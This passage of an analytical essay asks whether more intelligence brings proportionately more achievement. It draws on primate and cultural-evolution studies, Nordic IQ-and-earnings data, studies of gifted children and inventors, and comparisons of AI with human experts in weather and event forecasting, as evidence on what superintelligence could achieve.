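The children and chimpanzees did equally well on the physical tasks, but the children did about twice as well on the social ones. The gap was widest in copying, the skill that cumulative culture depends on most.

The detailed results are less clear-cut. Children beat both kinds of ape on three of the four tasks about cause and effect, such as using a noise to work out where a reward was hidden. Herrmann and colleagues concede that the distinctive human ability may therefore be a general grasp of hidden causes, including other people's intentions. That would be much closer to what most people mean by intelligence.

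The study also compared toddlers with chimpanzees that were ten years old on average and so had several more years of experience. Older children might have done far better than the chimpanzees on the physical tasks, but researchers could not have separated the children's own ability from what they had learned at school. The study is good evidence that humans start out with a special gift for learning from others, but it doesn't rule out other mental advantages in adults.

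### The same brains, for most of history

David Chapman points out that human power grew long after human brains reached roughly their modern form. Agriculture is about 10,000 years old and the steam engine about 300. Brains that stayed roughly the same can't by themselves explain this growth, so his point counts against the whole premise, not only against the comparison with chimpanzees.

Constant intelligence can explain the rise of civilisation if intelligence sets the speed at which knowledge accumulates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that useful knowledge grew by 0.1% in each 25-year generation for 300,000 years. It would end up about 160,000 times as large, and half of the total growth would fall within roughly the last 17,000 years. An observer would see almost no growth for a very long time, then a sudden rise, although intelligence and the growth rate had both stayed constant.

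Real history was less smooth, and people with the same brains progressed at very different speeds in different places, so intelligence was not the only influence on the rate. Chapman's argument shows that a human brain is not enough to produce civilisation quickly, but it doesn't settle whether a better brain would have produced it sooner. Chimpanzees have had as much time as humans and have accumulated very little.

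### The collective brain

Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016), in *Innovation in the collective brain*, compare people in a society to neurons in a brain. No single neuron has a thought, and in their view innovation likewise doesn't depend on individual geniuses. New ideas come from lucky accidents, small improvements and, above all, the recombination of existing ideas. The rate of innovation depends on how many people are in contact, how accurately they learn from each other and how much their ideas vary. In LSE's *Our collective genius and why we are all getting smarter* (2016), Muthukrishna says that for an innovator "it's better to be social rather than smart".

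One piece of evidence for the role of accumulated culture is how often several people make the same discovery independently, which suggests that somebody will combine the necessary ideas and observations once they are widely available. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, and Scheele, Priestley and Lavoisier all discovered oxygen. At least 22 people invented incandescent light bulbs before Edison and Swan. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace each arrived at natural selection after reading Thomas Malthus on population and travelling among islands full of diverse species.

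This is a strong argument that Darwin was replaceable, but a weaker one that intelligence was unimportant. Malthus had many readers, and hardly any of them thought of natural selection. Muthukrishna and Henrich also acknowledge that they rely on examples because nobody has systematically analysed a random set of innovations. Even the accidental discoveries they cite needed someone able to use them. Charles Goodyear discovered how to harden rubber when some touched a hot stove, but he already knew why the rubber industry needed a way to harden it.

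The philosopher Magnus Vinding extends the argument to machines in *When Machines Improve Machines*. He argues that an enormous system of people and existing tools builds new tools, and that human ingenuity is only one component of that system. He quotes the software engineer Ramez Naam, who says that people collaborating with the help of software and online knowledge are already superhuman intelligences. Vinding writes that if everyone woke up tomorrow with an IQ of 200, cars would go no faster and power stations would produce no more energy.

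He accepts that cleverer people might improve the cars and power stations sooner. But he thinks the room for improvement is small, since most such machines already reach 15 to 40% of the maximum efficiency that physics allows, so their efficiency can't double more than a couple of times. That limit is real, but it applies only to improving existing machines, not to inventing new kinds, as the telephone was when horses carried letters.

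### Culture needs capable minds

The simplest reply to Henrich is that learning from others is itself a cognitive skill. Copying a knot requires seeing which movements matter, and choosing whom to copy requires judging who is good at something. *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission in birds, non-human primates, and fossil hominins* (Lefebvre, 2013) reviews evidence that bird and primate species with larger relevant brain regions tend to innovate, use tools and learn socially more often. Lefebvre suggests that all three may draw on one general intelligence.

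Henrich's own theory gives intelligence a larger role than his slogans suggest. He argues that human brains grew over the last two million years because people needed to absorb and store more and more culture, and that larger brains in turn allowed more culture. In the simulation that Muthukrishna and Henrich describe, "smart ancestors" make this process more likely to begin, because social learning is useful only if somebody has already discovered things worth copying. *Not by transmission alone* (2021) argues that most work on cultural evolution concentrates on how ideas spread and neglects how people invent them.

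Culture also makes individuals more intelligent. Muthukrishna and Henrich use this to explain the large rise in IQ scores over time. The forum essay *Limits to Learning* gives the example of counting to a hundred, which small children learn but hardly anyone would invent alone. But the essay goes too far when it concludes that individual humans and chimpanzees differ little or not at all in intelligence. None of the chimpanzees raised in human homes acquired anything like a human child's language.

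So intelligence and culture are complements, meaning that each is worth more when there is more of the other. Asking which one built civilisation is like asking whether the length or the width of a field produces its area. One can still ask what would happen if one increased while the other stayed the same, and AI could increase both.

### One brilliant system or millions of connected ones

If individual intelligence matters most, a single superintelligence working alone could achieve an enormous amount. On the cultural account, a lone mind with nothing to inherit would be in much the same position as Strain's men. But AI models do inherit culture, because developers train them on a large part of what people have written. *Limits to Learning* compares this training to human imitation. Such a system starts with far more culture than any person could absorb, but it still lacks whatever nobody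 wrote down, as Franklin's crew did despite their good library.

*Limits to Learning* holds that a lone system could not get far beyond the knowledge it inherits, because new knowledge comes from trial and error. It asks whether the reader would rather have an IQ of 200 or all the research papers of the next fifty years. Most people would probably take the papers, but these would contain the thinking of millions of researchers as well as their data, so the choice doesn't separate the value of intelligence from the value of experience.

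The game of Go is a clearer test. AlphaGo Zero, a program by Google DeepMind, was given only the rules and no human games, yet within days it surpassed what people had learned over centuries. *Limits to Learning* explains that the program could produce almost unlimited data by playing against itself. That explanation is reasonable, and it implies that a lone system can do without other people's experience where it can easily generate its own.

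The cultural account is more optimistic than the intelligence account about what large numbers of connected AI systems could do. Human culture may have accumulated slowly because people take decades to learn, explain themselves badly, and die without passing on most of what they know. A trained AI model can be copied in full. In Henrich's model, this reduces α, the loss in copying, to zero, so even a population of one would never lose a skill.

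But exact copying also reduces β to zero, because identical copies don't vary. Copying then loses nothing but can't produce accidental improvements, and a thousand copies may all make the same mistake. Muthukrishna and Henrich warn that even among people, too much contact can reduce the variety of ideas. Developers can make copies more varied by giving them different tasks, information or training. Most current models also don't keep learning while they work, so a copy that discovers something has to write it down for the others, as a person would, or wait until developers train a new model on it.

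How well people are connected might matter as much as how many of them there are. *Greater than the sum of its parts?* (2017) presents a mathematical model of toolmaking. In the model, the number of tools a population can sustain rises with the square of its size for tools invented in a single leap, and with the fourth power for tools that combine earlier ones. If two equal groups merged, they would therefore have twice as many tools of the first kind as they had between them when separate, and eight times as many of the second. Part of this advantage comes from an assumption that larger groups lose fewer tools, and such losses matter less to AI systems with backups.

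Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, treat collectives of AI agents as one of four possible routes to superintelligence. They estimate that hardware, spending and better algorithms together multiply effective computing power by about ten each year. If that continued for ten years, developers could run about ten billion copies of a system for every copy they can run today, which is more than the number of people on Earth. They caution that more advanced systems might each need far more computing power, so developers could run fewer of them.

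An early example is OpenAI's solution to the forced Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). This shows that a large group of agents can make a major discovery, but it doesn't show how much they gained from sharing results rather than from making so many attempts. The problem was also in mathematics, where agents can check ideas on a computer. If no AI system knew to test for cyanide, somebody would have to eat manioc prepared in a new way for years before anyone learned it was dangerous, even if a million connected systems could then share that finding within seconds.

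## Do more intelligent people achieve proportionately more?

People who grow up in the same country share much the same culture but differ in intelligence, so researchers can follow them through life to see what extra intelligence adds. *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (Kording and Marinescu, 2025) cites two such studies as evidence that returns to intelligence level off. One followed gifted children in California, and the other compared the test scores of Swedes at different levels of pay. Several other studies, mostly of science and invention, suggest that returns don't level off.

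IQ has no natural unit, so "proportionately" here means that the same increase in test score, such as one standard deviation (15 IQ points), goes with as much extra achievement near the top of the scale as in the middle.

### Top earners in three Nordic countries

For decades, Sweden tested almost every young man for military service. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) matched the scores of about 59,000 men to their later wages. Overall, better-paid men had clearly higher scores, but above about €60,000 a year the average score levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean, an IQ of about 115. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them. Occupational prestige showed a similar but weaker plateau.

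Wash Park Prophet's *Are the best-paying jobs with the highest prestige done by individuals* (2023) points out that the top 1% of this sample is only about 590 men, so the slight fall at the very top could be chance. The plateau is harder to attribute to chance, because it covers roughly the top tenth of earners.

It does not appear in Finland, though. In *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (2023), Terviö made the same comparison for 336,000 Finnish men, using army tests and average earnings between ages 35 and 45. Below the top tenth of earners, the Finnish and Swedish curves look very similar. Above it, the Finnish curve gets steeper. Men at the 80th percentile of earnings were on average at about the 60th percentile on the test, men at the 90th were at about the 68th, and the top 1% were at the 80th. In Terviö's data, every wage in the top 1% was replaced with the median of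 that group, which would tend to flatten the curve, so the true one may be steeper still. Terviö, Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg later found almost the same pattern in Norway, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024).

Nobody has explained why Sweden is different. The blogger persistentruminator, in *IQ & Income*, suggests that the Swedish men were earlier in their careers, and reads the Swedish graphs as showing that the plateau fades by the twentieth year of work. But Terviö chose the ages of 35 to 45 because the Swedish researchers had used them. Terviö guesses that future high earners in Sweden took the test less seriously, or that the two countries distinguish earnings from capital income differently.

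Capital income could matter a good deal, since business owners can often take their rewards as dividends instead of wages. *The Different Returns to Cognitive Ability in the Labor and Capital Markets* (Bastani, Karlsson and Waldenström, 2023) studied about 1.2 million Swedish men and estimated that one standard deviation of ability went with 20% more labour earnings and 60% more capital income. Family background explains part of this, but even between brothers the effect on capital income was more than twice the effect on earnings. Swedish wages therefore understate what able men earn in total, although the paper did not test whether adding capital income would remove the plateau.

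With two similar countries showing no plateau, the Swedish result is a weak basis for a general law.

### What a plateau can hide

Keuschnigg and colleagues measured how intelligent high earners are, which is different from how much intelligent people earn. An invented example shows how much the two can differ. Suppose 1,000 people have high ability and 9,000 have ordinary ability, and a few in each group become well paid or extremely well paid.

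| | High ability | Ordinary ability | Share with high ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10% |
| Well paid | 300 | 450 | 40% |
| Extremely well paid | 6 | 18 | 25% |

The extremely well paid are less able on average than the well paid, but ability still helps people become extremely well paid. A person of high ability is three times as likely as anyone else to do so, compared with six times as likely to become well paid. A plateau like Sweden's therefore suggests that luck, family or personality matters more at the very top, but it doesn't show that extra intelligence stops helping.

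The same caution applies to chief executives. Keloharju and Knüpfer (2015) used test scores for more than a million Swedish men and found that the median head of a large company was in the top 17% for cognitive ability. About one man in six is that clever, so other factors must determine which of them run large companies. But this doesn't show whether a cleverer executive would run one better.

Pay is also a poor measure of achievement. Böhm, Metzger and Strömberg (2018), in *Since You're So Rich, You Must*, found no evidence that talent in Swedish finance had improved, on average or at the top, while pay there rose extraordinarily. Some of what able people earn comes at other people's expense. Bastani and colleagues found that investors one standard deviation higher in ability earned an extra 0.8 percentage points a year on listed shares. When one investor beats the market, others must fall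 behind it. Pay can also understate achievement, since a scientist whose discovery saves thousands of lives may earn no more than a dentist.

### Terman's missing laureates

The Californian study began in 1921, when the Stanford psychologist Lewis Terman selected about 1,500 children, most with an IQ of at least 135, which is roughly the top 1%. Many did well in their careers, but none won a Nobel Prize. Two boys whom Terman tested but rejected because their scores were too low, William Shockley and Luis Alvarez, later won the Nobel Prize in Physics.

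This story would be unsurprising even if intelligence mattered enormously, though people often tell it to show that intelligence stops mattering above a certain level. Suppose a child in the top 1% is 50 times as likely as any other child to win a Nobel Prize. The other 99% of children would still win about two-thirds of the prizes, because there are so many more of them. And since the prizes are so rare, a group of 1,500 children would most likely win none, even with odds 50 times better than normal. Terman's misses do show that a childhood test is a bad way to pick out individual laureates.

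Comparing Terman's children with each other would also mislead, because of range restriction. Scores within the top 1% have less than a third of the spread of scores in the whole population. If ability and success have a correlation of 0.5 in the population, and the relationship is linear, the correlation within the top 1% is only about 0.18. Ability then explains about 3% of the variation in success instead of 25%, even though each IQ point still goes with the same average increase in success.

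Many tests make this worse because their scores don't distinguish between very able people. The psychologist Camilla Benbow points out that the top 1% runs from an IQ of about 137 to over 200, more than a third of the whole range. She writes that essentially all future engineers and physical scientists with exceptional ability score close to the maximum on college entrance exams by the time they reach high school (Benbow 2009). The Swedish and Finnish armies summarize their test results on a scale of one to nine, with each band half a standard deviation wide. By that definition, the top band starts at an IQ of about 126, so a man who just makes the top 4% gets the same score as a man who is one in a million.

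Random error in test scores also flattens the curve. If a fifth of the variation in scores is noise, people who score 45 points above the mean have abilities only about 36 points above it, on average, because luck raised some of their scores. A study that takes their scores at face value will mistake the achievements of people 36 points above the mean for those of people 45 points above it.

### Within the top 1%

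Higher ability in youth went with better results on most of the occupational, educational, health and social outcomes examined in four long-running studies, which together followed 48,558 people in the United States and Britain. *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?* (Brown, Wai and Chabris, 2021) used these studies to test the popular version of the threshold idea, that an IQ above about 120 brings no further benefit or even does harm. A curve, which would allow for such a levelling-off or decline, almost never fitted the data noticeably better than a straight line. On average, ability explained about 26% of the differences in the outcomes it predicted best and almost none in others.

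A straight line means constant returns. This is good evidence against a threshold at 120, since more than 4,000 people in a representative sample of that size would score above it. It is much weaker evidence about the top 1%, since fewer than 500 people in the sample would be in that group.

The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth has far more people at that level. The psychologist Julian Stanley started it at Johns Hopkins University in the early 1970s, and avoided test ceilings by giving children of about 12 the SAT, an exam for university applicants. The researchers have since followed more than 5,000 of them. In *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* (2008), Park, Lubinski and Benbow tracked 1,586 participants from the top 1% for more than 25 years. The higher their maths score by the age of 13, the more likely they were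 to have a patent or a scientific publication as adults. This was true within each group when participants were divided by highest degree (bachelor's, master's or doctorate), so the high scorers weren't ahead merely because they had stayed in education longer.

Lubinski and Kell (2018) divide the top 1% into quarters by score and conclude that there is no threshold beyond which more ability stops mattering. They report odds ratios between quarters including 2.31 and 4.55. If 2% of the lower group achieved something, about 4.5% of the higher group would achieve it at the first ratio and about 8.5% at the second. These gaps are large, given that all of these children would count as gifted.

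An even more select group did better still. *When lightning strikes twice* (Makel, 2016) reports on 259 people whom Duke University identified in childhood as having IQs of about 160 or more. By age 40, 37% had doctorates and 9% held patents, compared with under 2% and 1% of the general population (Lubinski and Benbow, 2021).

Those comparisons with the general population exaggerate the effect of ability. The children's families entered them for a talent search, and Nature (2016) describes how such programmes later supported many of them. Comparisons within the top 1% are more convincing because everyone was selected in a similar way, though the highest scorers may still have received more encouragement.

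Extra ability multiplied these gifted children's chance of an outstanding career, but the chance stayed small, and most had fairly ordinary careers. Statistical Modeling's *Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females* (2015), a blog post by one of the participants, quotes a follow-up after four decades. The participants had 681 patents and 7,572 refereed articles between them, but only 4.1% had tenure at a major research university, 2.3% were top executives at well-known or Fortune 500 companies and 2.4% were lawyers at major firms. More than nine in ten held none of these positions.

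### Why invention rises more steeply than pay

The best data on invention come from Finland. *The Social Origins of Inventors* (Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues, 2017) linked patent records to the army test scores and family backgrounds of 352,668 men. The study used the test's section on completing visual patterns because schooling affects that section least. The chance of becoming an inventor rose slowly with score across most of the range and then steeply, so men with the very highest scores were five to six times as likely to invent something as men in the middle.

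Some of that difference comes from upbringing, since able men tend to have educated parents. *Parental Education and Invention* (Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues, 2023) used the distance from parents' birthplaces to the nearest university to separate the effect of their education from other advantages, and found that it was large. But even after the 2017 analysis allowed for parents' income, occupation and education, men between the 91st and 95th percentiles of ability were 2.4 percentage points more likely to invent than men just below the middle, and those in the top 5% were 3.5 points more likely. These are big effects, since the average chance was only 0.9%. An effect of ability also remained when Aghion and colleagues compared brothers.

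The pattern was different in other professions. VoxEU's *The social origins and IQ of inventors* estimates that if every man had been in the top tenth for ability, the chance of becoming an inventor would have risen by 183% and the chance of becoming a doctor by 86%, while the chance of becoming a lawyer would not have changed. Intelligence may still help lawyers, because the figures record who entered each profession, not how well they did the work. Someone already clever enough to pass the exams gains nothing at that stage from being cleverer.

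Inventiveness may rise so steeply with ability because an invention has to succeed at several steps. An inventor has to notice a problem, think of a solution, make it work, show that it is new and find someone to pay for it. Someone who is 40% more likely than average to succeed at each of five independent steps is 5.4 times as likely to succeed at all five. Advantages compound less in wages because employers often pay by job and seniority, so two engineers with the same title may earn similar amounts even if one has ten patents and the other has none.

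So the Swedish and Finnish results can both be right, because average ability could level off among the best-paid wage earners in a country where invention still rises steeply with ability. The results on invention matter more to the question of what superintelligence could do, since a new drug or machine benefits people whether or not its inventor grows rich.

However, patent data count anyone with a patent as an inventor, so a better bottle cap counts as much as the transistor. Only 19% of the Finnish inventors were in the top 5% for ability. Intelligence and family resources were also complements. Aghion and colleagues estimate that having a high-earning father instead of a poor one raised the chance of inventing by more than three times as much for top scorers as for average scorers. Some able boys from poor homes never became inventors because they lacked those resources.

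### Gains that go to other people

Studies of individuals don't measure how a person's intelligence benefits other people. The economist Garett Jones argues in his 2015 book *Hive Mind* that these benefits are larger than the private ones, so a person's income depends more on the average intelligence of their country than on their own. One extra IQ point is associated with about 1% higher wages within a country, while one extra point in the national average is associated with about 6% higher output per person when countries are compared. Jones suggests that more intelligent people save more, cooperate more readily, vote for better policies and make fewer of the mistakes that ruin a whole team's work.

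The sixfold gap probably overstates the spillovers, so it doesn't show that studies of wages miss most of the returns to intelligence. The national scores are poor data. For many countries, the best-known collections rely on small, unrepresentative samples, sometimes only of children, and they fill in some missing scores with those of neighbouring countries. Even perfect scores wouldn't show how much intelligence adds to a country's wealth. Wealth pays for schooling, nutrition and health care, all of which raise test scores, and good government could raise both wealth and scores.

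Studies of individual scientists give firmer evidence on a much smaller scale. Aghion and colleagues point to research by Pierre Azoulay and others on 112 eminent scientists who died prematurely. The deaths were unrelated to how their co-authors' work was going, so a change in that work afterwards shows what the eminent scientists had contributed. The co-authors' output, adjusted for quality, fell by a lasting 5 to 8%. Similar research on inventors found that they gain a lot from their collaborators. These benefits don't come from intelligence alone, because an eminent scientist also brings grants, equipment and introductions.

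### Minds outside the human range

Even the best of these studies covers a narrow range of intelligence. By the usual definition, only about one person in 30,000 has an IQ of 160 or more, so a representative sample the size of Brown and colleagues' would include, on average, one or two such people.

As with the comparison between chimpanzees and humans, curves that fit the same data can give very different predictions beyond it. The Swedish study estimated that one standard deviation of ability goes with 20% more earnings. If each further standard deviation adds 20% of the average person's earnings, someone four standard deviations above average, at an IQ of 160, earns 1.8 times the average. If the gains compound, that person earns about 2.1 times the average. Ability and year of birth together explained only 5% of the differences in earnings in that study, so data on a handful of people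 at that level couldn't show which rule was right. At twenty standard deviations above average, if such a score meant anything, the first rule would give 5 times the average and the second 38. A third rule, under which gains stop at an IQ of 170, would give similar results up to 160 but only about 2 times the average at twenty standard deviations.

The people in these studies also shared limits that had little to do with intelligence. Even the most intelligent Finnish inventor had one career and the same number of hours in the day as everyone else, and he couldn't make a thousand copies of himself to try a thousand designs. He also needed the same workshops and materials as his colleagues to test a design. An AI system would escape the limits of being one person, but it might still need the workshops and materials. Comparing one person with another cannot show how much either kind of limit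 held people back.

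## Are human experts already close to the best performance possible?

Studies of people can show whether the most capable people outperform other capable people, but not how much better than the best human it is possible to be. If the best human performance at a task is already close to the best possible, a superintelligence could add little, however well it reasoned. François Chollet argued in March 2026 that clever people are not far from optimal. Recent comparisons of AI systems with experts at forecasting events, predicting the weather and diagnosing illness give some evidence on whether he is right.

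### Chollet's ball

Chollet's claim rests on his definition of intelligence as efficient learning. He calls this efficiency a "conversion ratio", which has a best possible value because a given amount of experience contains only so much information. He compares raising intelligence to "making the ball rounder" rather than building a taller tower, since polishing a ball that is already nearly round hardly changes it. He accepts that individual people fall somewhat short of the optimum and that machines will have faster processing, unlimited working memory and perfect recall, but he thinks people can get most of those advantages from external tools.

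Noah Smith had made a similar conjecture a year earlier, suggesting that people specialise in a few kinds of thinking, such as finding patterns in sparse data and forming judgements, and may have come close to the theoretical maximum in those. Smith wrote that the mathematician Terence Tao seems superhuman when discussing mathematics but only fairly smart when discussing where to get lunch. AI might overtake Tao at mathematics and never become much better than a thoughtful person at choosing a lunch. That is plausible, because the quality of a lunch depends mostly on the restaurants nearby and the tastes of the person eating. It is less clear which important tasks are limited in the same way.

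Towell's blog post *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, a reply to Chollet, accepts that people learn very efficiently but argues that human intelligence is close to optimal only for the kinds of problems that evolution tested. People can keep about seven things in mind at once, enough to follow the relationships in a small group or plan a short series of steps. Someone can write down 500 variables in a notebook but still has to relate them a few at a time, and so may never see a pattern that involves all of them. Towell's example is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. A protein's shape depends on how all its parts affect each other, and biologists with supercomputers had worked on the problem for decades.

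Towell also appeals to the "no free lunch" theorem, but this is weak support because, as Yudkowsky told Chollet in 2017, the real world is not a random draw from all possible problems. AlphaFold is better evidence, since it shows a large gap between human methods and the best possible performance on a problem that matters. But it doesn't refute Chollet, because it was hardly an efficient learner: it learned from more than 100,000 protein structures that people had worked out in laboratories. It shows that machines can greatly outperform people at a task even if nothing learns much more efficiently than people do.

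### Why brains stopped growing

Another argument for the ceiling comes from evolution. Intelligence was so useful to our ancestors that natural selection should have kept increasing it until further increases brought no net benefit. If so, people are about as intelligent as it is worth being.

Natural selection stops favoring more intelligence when the added drawbacks outweigh the added benefits, and that can happen while the benefits are still large. Big heads make birth dangerous, and the brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a brain of size x has benefits of 20√x and drawbacks of 2x. Selection would then favor a larger brain until x reaches 25, where the benefit is 100. If each unit of brain had half the drawbacks, the best size would be four times as large, at 100, and the benefit would double to 200, even though each added unit brings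 less benefit than the one before.

Machines aren't limited in size by the birth canal, as human brains are, and they can use much more energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so a data centre that draws 100 megawatts uses as much power as five million brains. Developers still have to pay for chips and electricity, but those costs are unrelated to the limits on our ancestors' brains.

Selection also favoured traits that led to more surviving children, and a talent for scientific discovery or proving theorems would not have done so on the savannah. People could copy a clever neighbour's inventions without the biological burden of a larger brain, so selection may have produced less intelligence than would have been best for the group. The argument from evolution is therefore mostly about the biological burden of intelligence for one kind of animal, and it provides very little evidence about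 how much a more intelligent system could achieve.

### Errors that reasoning can't remove

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to far outperform people, as it has in chess, at relatively few real-world cognitive tasks. They argue that in many others, human performance is already close to the limit because most of the remaining error comes from chance, which no reasoning can remove. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly in teams, at either forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or persuading people to act against their own interests.

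Forecasters often measure their accuracy with the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the true chance of an event is q and the forecast is p, the expected score is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The second term is the forecaster's mistake, which a perfect forecaster can reduce to zero. The first term is the irreducible error. For an event with a true chance of 70%, it is 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21, so no forecaster can expect to do better than that.

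| Forecast for an event with a true chance of 70% | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.22 |
| 70% | 0.21 |
| 80% | 0.22 |
| 90% | 0.25 |

A forecaster who is off by ten percentage points therefore scores only 0.01 worse than a perfect one. If human experts are usually that close, even a perfect superintelligence would barely outscore them.

However, the "true chance" depends on what the forecaster knows. Suppose governments survive 70% of the confidence votes that look a certain way in the newspapers. A forecaster who also reads what every member of parliament has told the local press might be able to split these votes into two-thirds that the government has a 95% chance of surviving and one-third that it has a 20% chance of surviving. The overall rate is still 70%, but the best expected score falls from 0.21 to about 0.085, so most of the error that looked irreducible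 came from not having read enough.

Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that human slowness doesn't matter in most areas is a weak point in their case. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, disagrees with it in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). He has come to think that people often use judgement as a substitute for analysis that would take them too long. Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer one question and monitored Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans to answer another. He estimates that a language model can do in half an hour what would take him a week.

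Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that extra reasoning has diminishing returns in complex systems such as societies, markets and the weather because reliable information about them is limited. Crime statistics can show roughly where and when crime is likely, but no system could predict exactly who will commit which crime and when, since nobody has data on people's moment-to-moment feelings and circumstances. That is surely right about individual crimes, but the existence of a limit doesn't show that people are near it. Police forces might still be far from making the best possible use of the statistics they have.

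### Chaos and the weather

Some systems are hard to predict even though they contain no chance at all. In a chaotic system, a tiny error in measuring the present grows exponentially until it ruins the forecast. Suppose the error doubles every two days. Measuring the present ten times as accurately then extends the forecast by

2 × log₂(10) ≈ 6.6 days

Instruments a hundred times better would add 13.3 days of warning, and a thousandfold improvement would add 19.9. Each extra week or so requires another tenfold improvement in the instruments, and reasoning can't replace the missing measurements.

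The meteorologist Edward Lorenz thought that more accurate measurements could not extend forecasts of the real atmosphere indefinitely, as they could on this simple account. In *The Predictability of a Flow Which Possesses Many Scales of Motion* (1969), he argued that small disturbances develop much faster than large ones. An error about a gust of wind soon becomes an error about a thundercloud, which more slowly becomes an error about a whole weather system. Measuring details half as large would therefore extend a forecast only by the time an error takes to spread from the new scale to the old one, and each further halving would add less time.

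In the standard theory of turbulence, each halving of the scale of measurement adds about 0.63 times as much warning as the one before. If the first halving added five days, the next would add about three and the one after that about two, and the total would never exceed 13.5 days. Forecasts therefore have a finite limit even with almost perfect data. Lorenz estimated this limit at about an hour for individual clouds, a few days for ordinary weather systems and a few weeks for the largest patterns. Meteorologists usually put the limit for useful day-by-day forecasts at around two weeks.

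A test with an AI weather model appears to contradict this. In *Testing the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with a Machine Learning Weather Model*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) used Google DeepMind's GraphCast to forecast the weather in 2020, then adjusted the starting conditions until the forecasts matched what actually happened. The adjustments cut the average error of ten-day forecasts by 86%, and the forecasts remained useful for more than 30 days.

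Nobody could have made those forecasts at the time, because choosing the starting conditions required knowing what happened next. The adjustments may also have corrected GraphCast's own flaws more than they corrected errors in the measurements. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting conditions to another AI model, Pangu-Weather, its error fell by at most 21%, and the benefit peaked at four days. Selz and Craig had already found in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2023) that Pangu-Weather fails to reproduce the rapid growth of very small errors, which makes the atmosphere look more predictable than it is. So the experiment is not evidence that human forecasters fall short, and it neither confirms nor overturns Lorenz's limit. It does suggest that better knowledge of the starting conditions would improve forecasts a lot within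 the first two weeks.

Hurricane forecasts are a fairer test, because forecasters make them before the storm arrives. AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's model predicts storms three days ahead about as well as earlier models did two days ahead. In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (September 2026), the meteorologist Michael Lowry compared it with the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts. By 6 September, the model had predicted the paths of that season's storms better than the center, by up to 30% for forecasts five days ahead. The two predicted the strength of storms about equally well.

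The center's forecasters clearly fell short on storm paths, even though they are among the best in the world and could consult both AI models and physical simulations. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people with good tools to keep up with AI in areas with a lot of irreducible error, but these forecasters didn't. The tie on storm strength is less informative, since the model and the forecasters may have reached a common limit or may both have much room to improve.

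DeepMind's hurricane model is a specialised program that learned patterns from weather records, not a better general reasoner than a meteorologist. It can't explain a forecast to a mayor or write a research paper. Smith suggests that many parts of nature may follow regularities that are too complicated for people to put into words but that AI can still use. The hurricane results fit that idea and show that people had not extracted everything useful from the existing data. They don't show that a more generally intelligent system would extract more than DeepMind's model does.

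### Professional forecasters against bots

In September 2026, AI systems took first and second place in the Metaculus Cup, a contest in which people and machines estimate the probability of future events. No AI had won it before, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). De Neufville cautions that such tournaments are more like exhibition matches than strict head-to-head tests.

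Rankings in the cup can be misleading because many people answer only some of the questions, while a bot can answer all of them. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that a bot built on a Claude model came 33rd out of 1,130 in the spring cup, in the top 3%. But it also came 33rd among the 54 entrants who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions, which put it in the bottom half of those who had made a serious effort. The summer winner beat the serious entrants too, which is much more impressive. Even so, the cup can't show whether the best professionals would have done better if they had worked as persistently as a machine.

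Metaculus also runs a stricter comparison, in which a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answer the same questions. There were 99 of these questions in spring 2026. *FutureEval Spring Results* gives typical examples from the wider contest, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the bots' average score per question against the professionals in each season, with zero meaning a tie.

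| Season | Bot team's score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals' lead in summer 2026 was far too small to distinguish from chance, but four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. Professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

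One would expect this if people were already at the ceiling and the bots had just reached it, but also if the bots were still improving and happened to be passing the human level in 2026. The small change between spring and summer doesn't show which is true, because Wilson found that it too could easily be chance.

The scores suggest that at least one team could have done better. Wilson notes that the average gap between the teams' scores was small compared with how much it varied from question to question. If both teams had used all the available information as well as possible, they would have given the same probabilities and tied on every question. Because their probabilities differed, at least one team must have fallen short on many questions, and the average of their forecasts would probably have scored better than either team's. With Brier scores, the average of two different forecasts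 always does better than the mean of their scores, by the square of half the difference between the forecasts. If one team says 60% and the other 80%, the gain is 0.1², or 0.01. Metaculus uses a different scoring rule, but the principle is the same. The gain is small, though, and doesn't reflect mistakes that both teams make.

De Neufville gives a more practical reason to expect further progress. AI forecasters sometimes fail to read web pages that people can read, make overconfident predictions or misapply probability. A system that ties with top professionals despite such basic faults probably isn't at its limit.

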